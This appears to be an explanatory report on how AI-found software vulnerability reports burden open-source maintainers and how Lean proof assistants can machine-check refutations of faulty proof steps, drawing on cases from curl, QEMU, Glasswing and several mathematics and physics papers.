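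Better reports did not mean less work for curl's maintainers. At April's rates, a typical week brought one vulnerability, two or three other bugs, and three or four reports that were neither. The reports in that last group outnumbered all the reports curl had received in a typical week in early 2025. In July 2026 the project accepted no vulnerability reports, to give its maintainers a rest. Since late October it has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them.

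### Forty-five reports with reproducers

Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches open-source projects for security flaws if their maintainers sign up. Early on 5 November 2026, curl received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Each came with a written report and a reproducer, and many also had a suggested patch. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

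| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) were right that curl had a bug, but only five (11%) were right that it had a vulnerability, which is what the email announced. Running a reproducer can show that curl misbehaves. To call the misbehaviour a vulnerability, the maintainers also have to believe that it could plausibly harm someone, which depends on how people use curl. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into.

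Shortly before the batch arrived, the maintainers had also decided to be stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and they now class more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might therefore have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, with the same code and reproducer.

The completely wrong report described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw and recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A reproducer does not prevent this kind of mistake. It can run as promised and show curl doing what the reporter objects to, like the test that wrongly requires `average([])` to equal 0.

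Other AI-assisted reviews of curl had similar results. Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* reports that a May scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, four of which the curl team rejected. Three of the four concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, delivered 22 issues. The team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

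People can agree on how a program behaves and still disagree about whether a bug is a vulnerability. In late 2025, someone reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a website whose name began with a dot, as in `.example.com`. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, though a user can set one up on their own computer. The curl team agreed that this was a bug, fixed it and added tests, but refused to list it as a vulnerability because hardly anyone could ever be affected. Another test run would not have helped resolve this disagreement. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and MITRE sided with curl more than four months later, in June 2026.

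The team moved much faster in September, when a researcher at Anthropic reported that curl could keep using memory after freeing it. The report included a complete software environment for reproducing the problem, and the team confirmed it within hours. The maintainers did not need to debate whether such a memory error was a bug, but they still had to judge its severity. They rated it high rather than critical because a successful attack would require many unlikely conditions.

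### What projects now require

In May 2026, GitHub tightened the rules of its bounty program for flaws in its own products. Its security team had received many reports with no proof of concept, or with attacks that worked only in theory. A complete submission now has to include a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete security impact, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Submitters also have to validate AI-assisted findings before sending them in, and they may lose standing on HackerOne if they report a kind of issue that GitHub has already ruled out.

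Requiring a reproducer to show impact matters as much as requiring it to run. Anthropic sent curl 45 reproducers, and most would presumably have met a rule that required only that they run, but the maintainers thought only five of the reports described vulnerabilities.

curl pays nothing, so it has less to withhold. Stenberg's guide for reporters, *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, asks for a self-contained script or program that the team can run to see the problem. The maintainers need one in any case, because they turn it into a permanent test for the fix. If the reporter leaves it out, they have to write it themselves. The guide also asks for a short opening paragraph in the reporter's own words, on the grounds that someone who can't write one doesn't yet understand the flaw.

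Fewer reporters understand the bugs they report now that agents find and submit them on their own. Many can no longer answer maintainers' follow-up questions, Robinson said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). A good reproducer lets a maintainer see the failure without the reporter's help, but the maintainer may still ask whether anyone would use the software that way and get no useful answer.

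Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. He asked anyone who uses AI to find a bug to read the documentation and write a patch as well. According to a personal blog post, *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, the kernel project responded by making the reporting channel public so that people can see what others have already reported.

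The same post claims that requiring a reproducer cuts the proportion of worthless reports by a factor of ten. That might have been true when reporters pasted in a chatbot's answer and had nothing to run. It is hard to believe for reports written with newer coding agents, since Claude Code produced proofs of concept for nearly all the false reports in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The rule probably still deters the laziest reporters, but maintainers have to inspect the reproducers that the others attach.

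### An abort in QEMU

QEMU is an open-source program that imitates a whole computer in software, so one machine can run another's operating system. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) writes that reports to the project began to climb around March 2026 and have become more plausible. They usually include at least a test case and a command line to run it, which QEMU's developers had long asked for. Bennée thinks an excellent report comes with a simple reproducer that is easy to run.

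One report, nearly 4,000 words long, came with a complicated reproducer. The report concerned migration, in which QEMU moves a running virtual machine to another host by sending its state as a stream of data. The reproducer was a test harness, written from scratch, that altered the stream in transit. Bennée read the report for a while before he worked out that it described how the receiving QEMU can get junk and abort if someone tampers with the stream.

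He found the text persuasive but found it hard to tell whether the problem was critical, and thought a migration specialist would probably have to look at it. The program does abort, but it has to do something when it receives corrupted data, and stopping may be better than carrying on. The severity depends largely on whether an attacker could realistically get at the stream, and if so, whether they could already do worse. The harness doesn't test this, because it does the tampering itself.

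A maintainer also has to check that a custom harness is fair before trusting its result. Bennée therefore asks reporters to have their agents rewrite such tests in QEMU's own test framework, which its developers already know. He suggests cutting passages that only speculate about the cause. He also suggests proposing a patch, since a patch often makes the problem clearer than the description does. He adds that if the patch turns into a huge redesign, the model may have misunderstood how the software works.

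The importance of a bug in QEMU also depends on where it is, and a crash that is urgent in one file could be almost irrelevant in another. The project treats flaws as security problems mainly where QEMU keeps untrusted virtual machines apart, as on a shared server. It excludes the code that translates instructions from one type of processor to another, because the developers never designed it to be secure. QEMU also emulates many obscure machines, and the developers expect people who use them to know where their software came from.

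Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential reports concern code that nobody actively looks after. Someone has sorted these reports, but Bennée thinks it unlikely that anyone will work on them. Reproducers don't change that, because they save time for a developer who has decided to investigate, and this code has hardly any developers.

### True reports that still overload a project

One reporter sent QEMU 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes, the project's record for a single reporter. Even if every issue were real and reproducible, someone would still have to read them, check for duplicates and decide which to handle first. OpenSSL's security team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that the reports and enquiries it receives had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70.

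Better evidence does not solve the problem of duplicate reports. If three people run the same model on the same code and each sends a perfect reproducer for the same bug, all three reports are correct, but the second and third give the maintainers no new information. Recognising the duplicates may also take some work, because different test cases can trigger the same mistake in different ways.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic has used its models to look for flaws in open-source software, and it publishes a ledger of some of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the ledger. The ledger held 7,349 entries in early November, so more than a fifth were duplicates. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, but VulnCheck, which sells information about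 vulnerabilities, questions how that rate accounts for duplicates. Both figures can be correct, because a duplicate can be a true positive. But a maintainer who hears "94% true" may expect much more new information than the reports contain.

Anthropic used to have people check its findings before sending them out, but the reviewers can't keep up. By October it had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Those maintainers now check the reports themselves, as curl's maintainers did with their 45.

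Severity ratings do little to help maintainers choose where to start. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model rated its findings as more serious than maintainers did, although Anthropic's ratings were nearly always within one level of those from the outside security firms it used. Maintainers may know of conditions that make a flaw hard to reach, or they may be reluctant to call their own bugs serious.

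### Ninety-nine reports from thousands of findings

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried sending fewer reports and doing more of the work themselves. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps:

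1. A Microsoft security model scanned the code.
2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers verified the remaining problems by hand and worked out a fix for each, spending about two days on each project.
4. The team sent the results privately to the maintainers.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in official releases. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix, and that the checked reports were much more efficient. At the old pace, one person would need 60 to 120 hours just to understand QEMU's 120 issues.

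A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that fixing vulnerabilities had replaced finding them as the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on how much time the maintainers had. If so, a reproducer helps mostly with a step that is no longer the slowest, and a suggested fix may be more useful, provided it is good. A few of the patches that Anthropic sent to curl were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through the long report and write the fix themselves.

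Mozilla had an advantage over most of these projects because it ran the search on its own code and had its own engineers to handle the results. Elektroniktidningen reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 180 severe, 80 moderate and 11 mild vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities across different versions of Firefox, compared with a record of 31 the year before. Few volunteer projects could fix hundreds of bugs that quickly, however good the test cases were.

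The share of reports that lead to a fix varies widely, even among programmes that check their findings. GitHub's Security Lab, which has people verify every report and attaches a proof of concept to each, puts its fix rate at 95% in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026). In the MDASH pilot, the rate was 56% by mid-November, though some of the other 44 problems may still have been in the queue. Anthropic's ledger lists 217 findings as fixed by maintainers, about 4% of those left after removing duplicates and withdrawals, but some projects fix bugs without announcing it.

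These rates don't measure the value of a reproducer. The programmes reported different bugs to different projects and allowed different amounts of time for a fix. The Security Lab's researchers also answer questions and help to write and test the fix, and they credit the whole combination for their 95% rate. The six projects in the pilot had all received support from a GitHub fund for open-source security, so they may have been better prepared than most to deal with the reports.

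A fairer comparison would use reports from one source to one project, some with a reproducer and some without. Published fix rates for the two groups are hard to find. The records of syzbot, a service that tests the Linux kernel with generated inputs and reports the crashes, could supply them, because syzbot can't produce a reproducer for every crash. But a higher fix rate for reports with a reproducer might not be due to the reproducer. syzbot can most easily reproduce bugs that occur every time, and developers would also find those easiest to track down without its help. To isolate the reproducer's effect, someone would have to take bugs that have reproducers and withhold the reproducer from a random half of the developers.

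## Machine-checked evidence against steps in a proof

Mathematicians can't run a proof to see whether it works, but an AI reviewer that finds a false step can still give the judge something to check by machine. Suppose a student hands in this proof that x² + 1 > x for every real number x:

1. For every real number x, x² ≥ x.
2. Since x² + 1 > x², it follows that x² + 1 > x.

The reviewer might argue in prose that step 1 is false because squaring a number doesn't always make it larger. It could also give the counterexample x = 1/2, whose square is 1/4, which the judge can confirm without a computer. In research mathematics, the counterexample may be complicated, and showing that it contradicts the step may take pages of argument. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can check that argument for the judge.

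### Refuting a step in Lean

To refute step 1 in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the reviewer translates the step into Lean's language and proves its negation:

```lean
theorem step_is_false : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 ≥ x := by
  intro h
  have h_half := h (1 / 2)
  norm_num at h_half
```

The first line states that x² ≥ x does not hold for every real number x. The other lines assume that it does, substitute 1/2 for x, and let Lean do the arithmetic, which leads to a contradiction. The judge needs to understand only the first line, because Lean checks the others.

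A small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs against basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Lean's kernel can still be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof concluded that some number never reaches 1 but did not identify one, as ITHome's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports. He then discovered that the same method could make Lean accept a plain contradiction. Another researcher reduced the problem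 to a short example that reproduced it, and Lean's developers added the missing check to the kernel on 28 July.

A specific number could have let judges check the claim without Lean. If the number led into a loop that never reached 1, anyone could have confirmed this by applying the rule.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

An AI prover given a translated step may prove it, prove its negation, or do neither. Only a proof of the negation refutes the step.

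Aristotle, an AI prover, worked through a few chapters of a real analysis textbook that Terence Tao wrote for use with Lean. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system found explicit counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written. The system proved all the other exercises it received. The exercises were already in Lean, so nobody had to translate them.

In *LeanMarathon* (2026), Aristotle did not finish proving two research results. After more than 40 hours on one paper, it left two parts unproved. After more than 24 hours on another, it had produced only the theorem statement and `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. LeanMarathon, the system that the paper introduces, proved every target statement from the same inputs, so a judge who took Aristotle's failures as evidence of a flaw would have rejected correct mathematics.

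Repeated failure can still be a warning. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an agent that kept failing to prove three statements about statistical learning theory and proposed ever more drastic changes to the proofs. The statements were false because of mistakes in the translation. The AI had reviewed them several times without noticing, and a person discovered the problem by constructing counterexamples. *AI4SLT* therefore recommends rechecking the statement when a proof keeps failing. But until someone found the counterexamples, the failures could equally have meant that the agent wasn't good enough to prove them.

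In the system that *Magenta* (2026) describes, a model decides after a failed Lean proof whether to blame the mathematics or the Lean code. It may blame the mathematics only if Lean's output exposes a mathematical error. If the proof is merely difficult or the evidence is ambiguous, it has to blame the code. This rule protects correct steps, but it also protects false steps that nobody manages to refute.

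### When the translation changes the claim

If the reviewer translates step 1 with ℕ (the natural numbers) instead of ℝ (the real numbers), the statement becomes true, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares and every larger natural number is less than its square. Lean then accepts a proof, and the student's false step appears correct. Trying 1/2 in Lean wouldn't expose the mistake, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 becomes 0.

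Translating a step into Lean can also make a true step false. For integers, a − b + b always equals a. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers must return a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, not 2, and Lean accepts this as a refutation.

Lean's result is correct for the formal statement in both cases, so the judge has to compare that statement with the original. A false refutation is easier to catch than a proof of the wrong statement because it includes a counterexample that the judge can test. Here, putting 2 and 3 into the original step gives 2 − 3 + 3 = 2, so the counterexample fails.

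The translation also has to include assumptions from earlier in the proof. If the student had begun with "let x be at least 1", step 1 would be true. A reviewer who left out this assumption could still refute the Lean version with x = 1/2.

Mistakes in translating statements into Lean happen in practice. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), a model proved a translated olympiad problem that Lean's subtraction had made easier than intended. The proof failed once the statement was corrected. *Lean-GAP* (2026), which translates exercises from a graduate algebra textbook, describes a handwritten Lean version of an exercise on the inverse of a product in a group. The inverses of the factors should appear in reverse order, and Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the handwritten version kept them in the original order.

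Another exercise in *Lean-GAP* is harder to classify. It asks the reader to show, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, that (1 + p) raised to the power p^(n−2) does not leave remainder 1 when divided by pⁿ. Aristotle refuted the Lean version with n = 1 and p = 3. Lean computes 1 − 2 as 0, so the exponent is 3⁰ = 1, and 4 does leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. In ordinary mathematics, the exponent would be 1/3, and the question would make no sense. The counterexample depends on Lean's subtraction, but the textbook did omit a condition, since it should have required n to be at least 2. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which studies defects in collections of Lean problems, has a separate category for problems that were already ambiguous or false before anyone translated them.

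People can also disagree about whether a formal statement matches a public claim, and running Lean again would not settle that disagreement. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a prize problem in mathematical physics. In the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes.

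### Checking AI solutions step by step

In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used Lean to check the steps of AI-written solutions to school and college mathematics problems. For each step, GPT-4o either decided that no check was needed or wrote a Lean statement that should be true if the step was correct. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an AI prover, then had up to 16 attempts to prove the statement. It never tried to prove the statement's negation, so the system could support a step or leave it undecided, but not refute it.

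The researchers applied this method to 43,652 steps from solutions by Llama 3.1. GPT-4o produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of them. The paper reports this share as 72.2%, but its counts give 70.6%. The remaining steps include those that needed no check and those that GPT-4o could not translate. The prover succeeded on 25,017 of the statements, or 81.2%.

The prover's failure to prove a step was weak evidence of a mistake. Steps it proved came from solutions with the right final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps it could not prove. These figures imply that the prover failed on about 14% of the translated steps from correct solutions and 24% of those from incorrect ones, so a failure multiplied the odds that the solution was wrong by only about 1.7. The researchers did not label individual steps as correct or incorrect, and a solution with a wrong answer can contain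 many correct steps, so these percentages do not measure how often the prover failed on incorrect steps or on correct ones.

Poor translations may account for many of the failures. GPT-4o-mini rated 5,733 of the Lean statements (18.6%) as poor matches for the original steps. The prover failed on a similar number, 5,792, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many statements are in both groups.

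They also tested whether the checks could help choose the best of five solutions to a problem. A small neural network turned each solution's sequence of results into a score. For comparison, they used reward models, which score a solution or its steps without giving any evidence. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
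|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 49.1% | 26.1% | 76.9% | 40.8% |
| Lean checks alone | 55.1% | 33.0% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Best single reward model | 58.1% | 34.7% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| Best pair of reward models | 59.6% | 35.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |
| Lean checks with a reward model | 60.0% | 36.3% | 80.4% | 52.4% |

For all four solvers, the Lean checks alone were less accurate than the best reward model. Combining the checks with a reward model gave the best results, but for three solvers the gain over a pair of reward models was less than one percentage point. Checking a step in Lean also took roughly four to eight times as many calls to a model. The translator and prover are now old, and better ones would probably leave fewer correct steps unproved.

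*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses formal checks only during training. Its method, FoVer, uses logic and theorem-proving tasks already written in a formal language, so software can label each step right or wrong without translating it first. A reward model trained on these labels also became better at judging steps in ordinary language. But the reward model gives the judge only a score, with no proof or counterexample to check.

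### Training models to find counterexamples

*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to refute statements. One model proposes a counterexample, and another writes a Lean proof that it works.

The training problems are theorems that Lean had already verified, with a condition removed from each. For example, removing the condition x ≥ 1 from the theorem "if x ≥ 1, then x² ≥ x" leaves "x² ≥ x" as the student's false step. Any counterexample must be less than 1, because the original theorem covers all the other numbers. The training gives partial credit for proving that a number fails the removed condition, and most of the credit for proving that it is a full counterexample. The number −3 would get only the partial credit, because it is less than 1 but its square, 9, is greater than −3. The number 1/2 would get both, because its square, 1/4, is less than 1/2. The method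 produced about 575,000 candidate problems, though some had no counterexample because the theorem remained true without the condition.

The researchers tested the trained system on two sets of about 3,000 Lean statements that they describe as unprovable. One set came from steps in AI-written proofs, and the other from faulty translations of correct theorems. The table shows how many statements the trained system and two of the nine other models refuted:

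| Model | Proof steps, one attempt | Proof steps, nine attempts | Translations, one attempt | Translations, nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54 | 150 | 31 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 144 | 234 | 69 | 186 |
| Trained system | 213 | 295 | 174 | 313 |

Even after nine attempts, the trained system left about 90% of each set undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sets contain inaccuracies, so the system may have missed fewer false statements than that. They used small models with seven or eight billion parameters, and report that the one proposing counterexamples often made mistakes in simple calculations.

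In the second set, the 313 refutations exposed faulty Lean translations of correct theorems. A judge who treated a refuted translation as a refuted theorem would have been wrong every time. The refutations are useful for checking a translation before anyone spends days trying to prove it.

An earlier draft of the paper contained an error of this kind. In one example, the claim was that a number sequence meeting certain conditions could not have x(14) = 523. A counterexample therefore needed x(14) = 523, but the draft specified a sequence in which x(14) was not 523. It labelled an answer with x(14) = 0 as correct, although that answer was consistent with the claim it was supposed to refute. Li and colleagues corrected the example and thank Terry Ding for pointing out the mistake.

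### Comparing Lean with written reviews

Written verdicts from a model can be accurate when the proofs are easy enough for it to follow. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The other three proofs were correct, but the judge had compared them with a longer human proof and objected that they left out a case the statement didn't require. The 26 out of 29 doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed.

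*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) is an algebra paper written with AI assistance. Several independent AI reviews had found no gaps in its arguments for two cases. On 31 July, the paper's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to translate it into Lean, and by the next day the attempt had revealed gaps in both arguments. The model repaired them and worked for eight days in total.

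The finished Lean version still didn't match the paper. A comparison with the manuscript on 9 August showed that two branches of the main theorem relied on extra assumptions that nobody had derived from the paper's own. Lean had accepted the proofs because they were valid under those assumptions. This is only one manuscript, but it shows that a formal check can expose gaps that several written reviews missed and still leave an important difference between the formal version and the paper for a reader to find.

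### An error in a physics paper

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found an error in a widely cited 2006 physics paper while adding standard results to a Lean library for physics. He had chosen the paper because its mathematics looked easy to translate and likely to be correct, so he had not expected to find an error.

The paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues concerns an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics with two Higgs doublets. The model is stable if its potential energy can't fall without limit. Apart from the case where both Higgs fields are zero, the energy has this form:

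energy = K × J₂(k) + K² × J₄(k)

Here K is any positive number, k is a list of three numbers that represents a direction, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on k. The paper claimed that the model is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

When J₄ is positive, the energy has a lowest value for each k because the K² term eventually outweighs the other one. This makes the claim look right, but there are infinitely many choices of k, and those lowest values can decrease without limit.

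In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It meets the paper's condition, because J₄ is zero only when k₁ is 1, and k₂ is then 0. Choosing k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) shows what goes wrong as the angle θ shrinks:

| θ in radians | Lowest energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | about −100 |
| 0.01 | about −10,000 |

Lean verified that this model meets the condition and is unstable. Tooby-Smith did not formalise the last step, from the false condition to the 2006 paper's main theorem. He considered it easy to see from the paper that the theorem restates the condition, so a judge still has to read the paper to confirm that the theorem is false.

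He did not use AI extensively, and he argues that writing and checking the Lean statements by hand gives extra assurance that they match the physics. The case therefore doesn't show that an AI reviewer would have found the error, but an AI could submit the same kind of evidence.

Tooby-Smith told the 2006 authors, who agreed and said a correction would follow, according to Focus' *Научные исследования по физике содержат ошибки*. The journal received the *Correction* (2026) on 16 April and published it on 6 July. Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work, because the error concerns only models on the boundary between stable and unstable. Also, many physicists consider only the K² term when they study stability, and the error does not affect their conclusions.

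### False steps in proofs of true theorems

Refuting a step does not necessarily refute the theorem. The student's theorem is true even though step 1 is false, because x² + 1 − x equals (x − 1/2)² + 3/4, which is always positive. A judge marking the proof should reject it, but a judge who wants to know whether they can rely on the theorem needs to look for another proof.

In 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir was translating mathematics into machine-readable form when he noticed a mistake in a proof that the French mathematician Norbert Roby published in 1965. Roby had failed to copy a symbol from one line to the next, which made the proof invalid. Part of modern geometry relied on that proof, but mathematicians found a somewhat newer one that worked, so the results that depended on Roby's should still stand, according to Lidovky.cz's *Matematici měli 59 let chybu v důležitém důkazu. Naštěstí se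 dala opravit*.

In *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, Paulson (2020) reports that one of his researchers, using Isabelle, another proof assistant, found a significant mistake in a quantum games paper with nearly a thousand citations. But in an exchange with Paulson about such errors, Manuel Eberl wrote that most are easy to fix and that many mathematicians don't consider them real mistakes. He thought that formalising almost any substantial handwritten proof would reveal some. One was hard to repair, and the solution was to prove a stronger theorem by a much more complicated argument. Even when a mistake was not trivial, Eberl found that authors replied to a polite email about it only around half the time.
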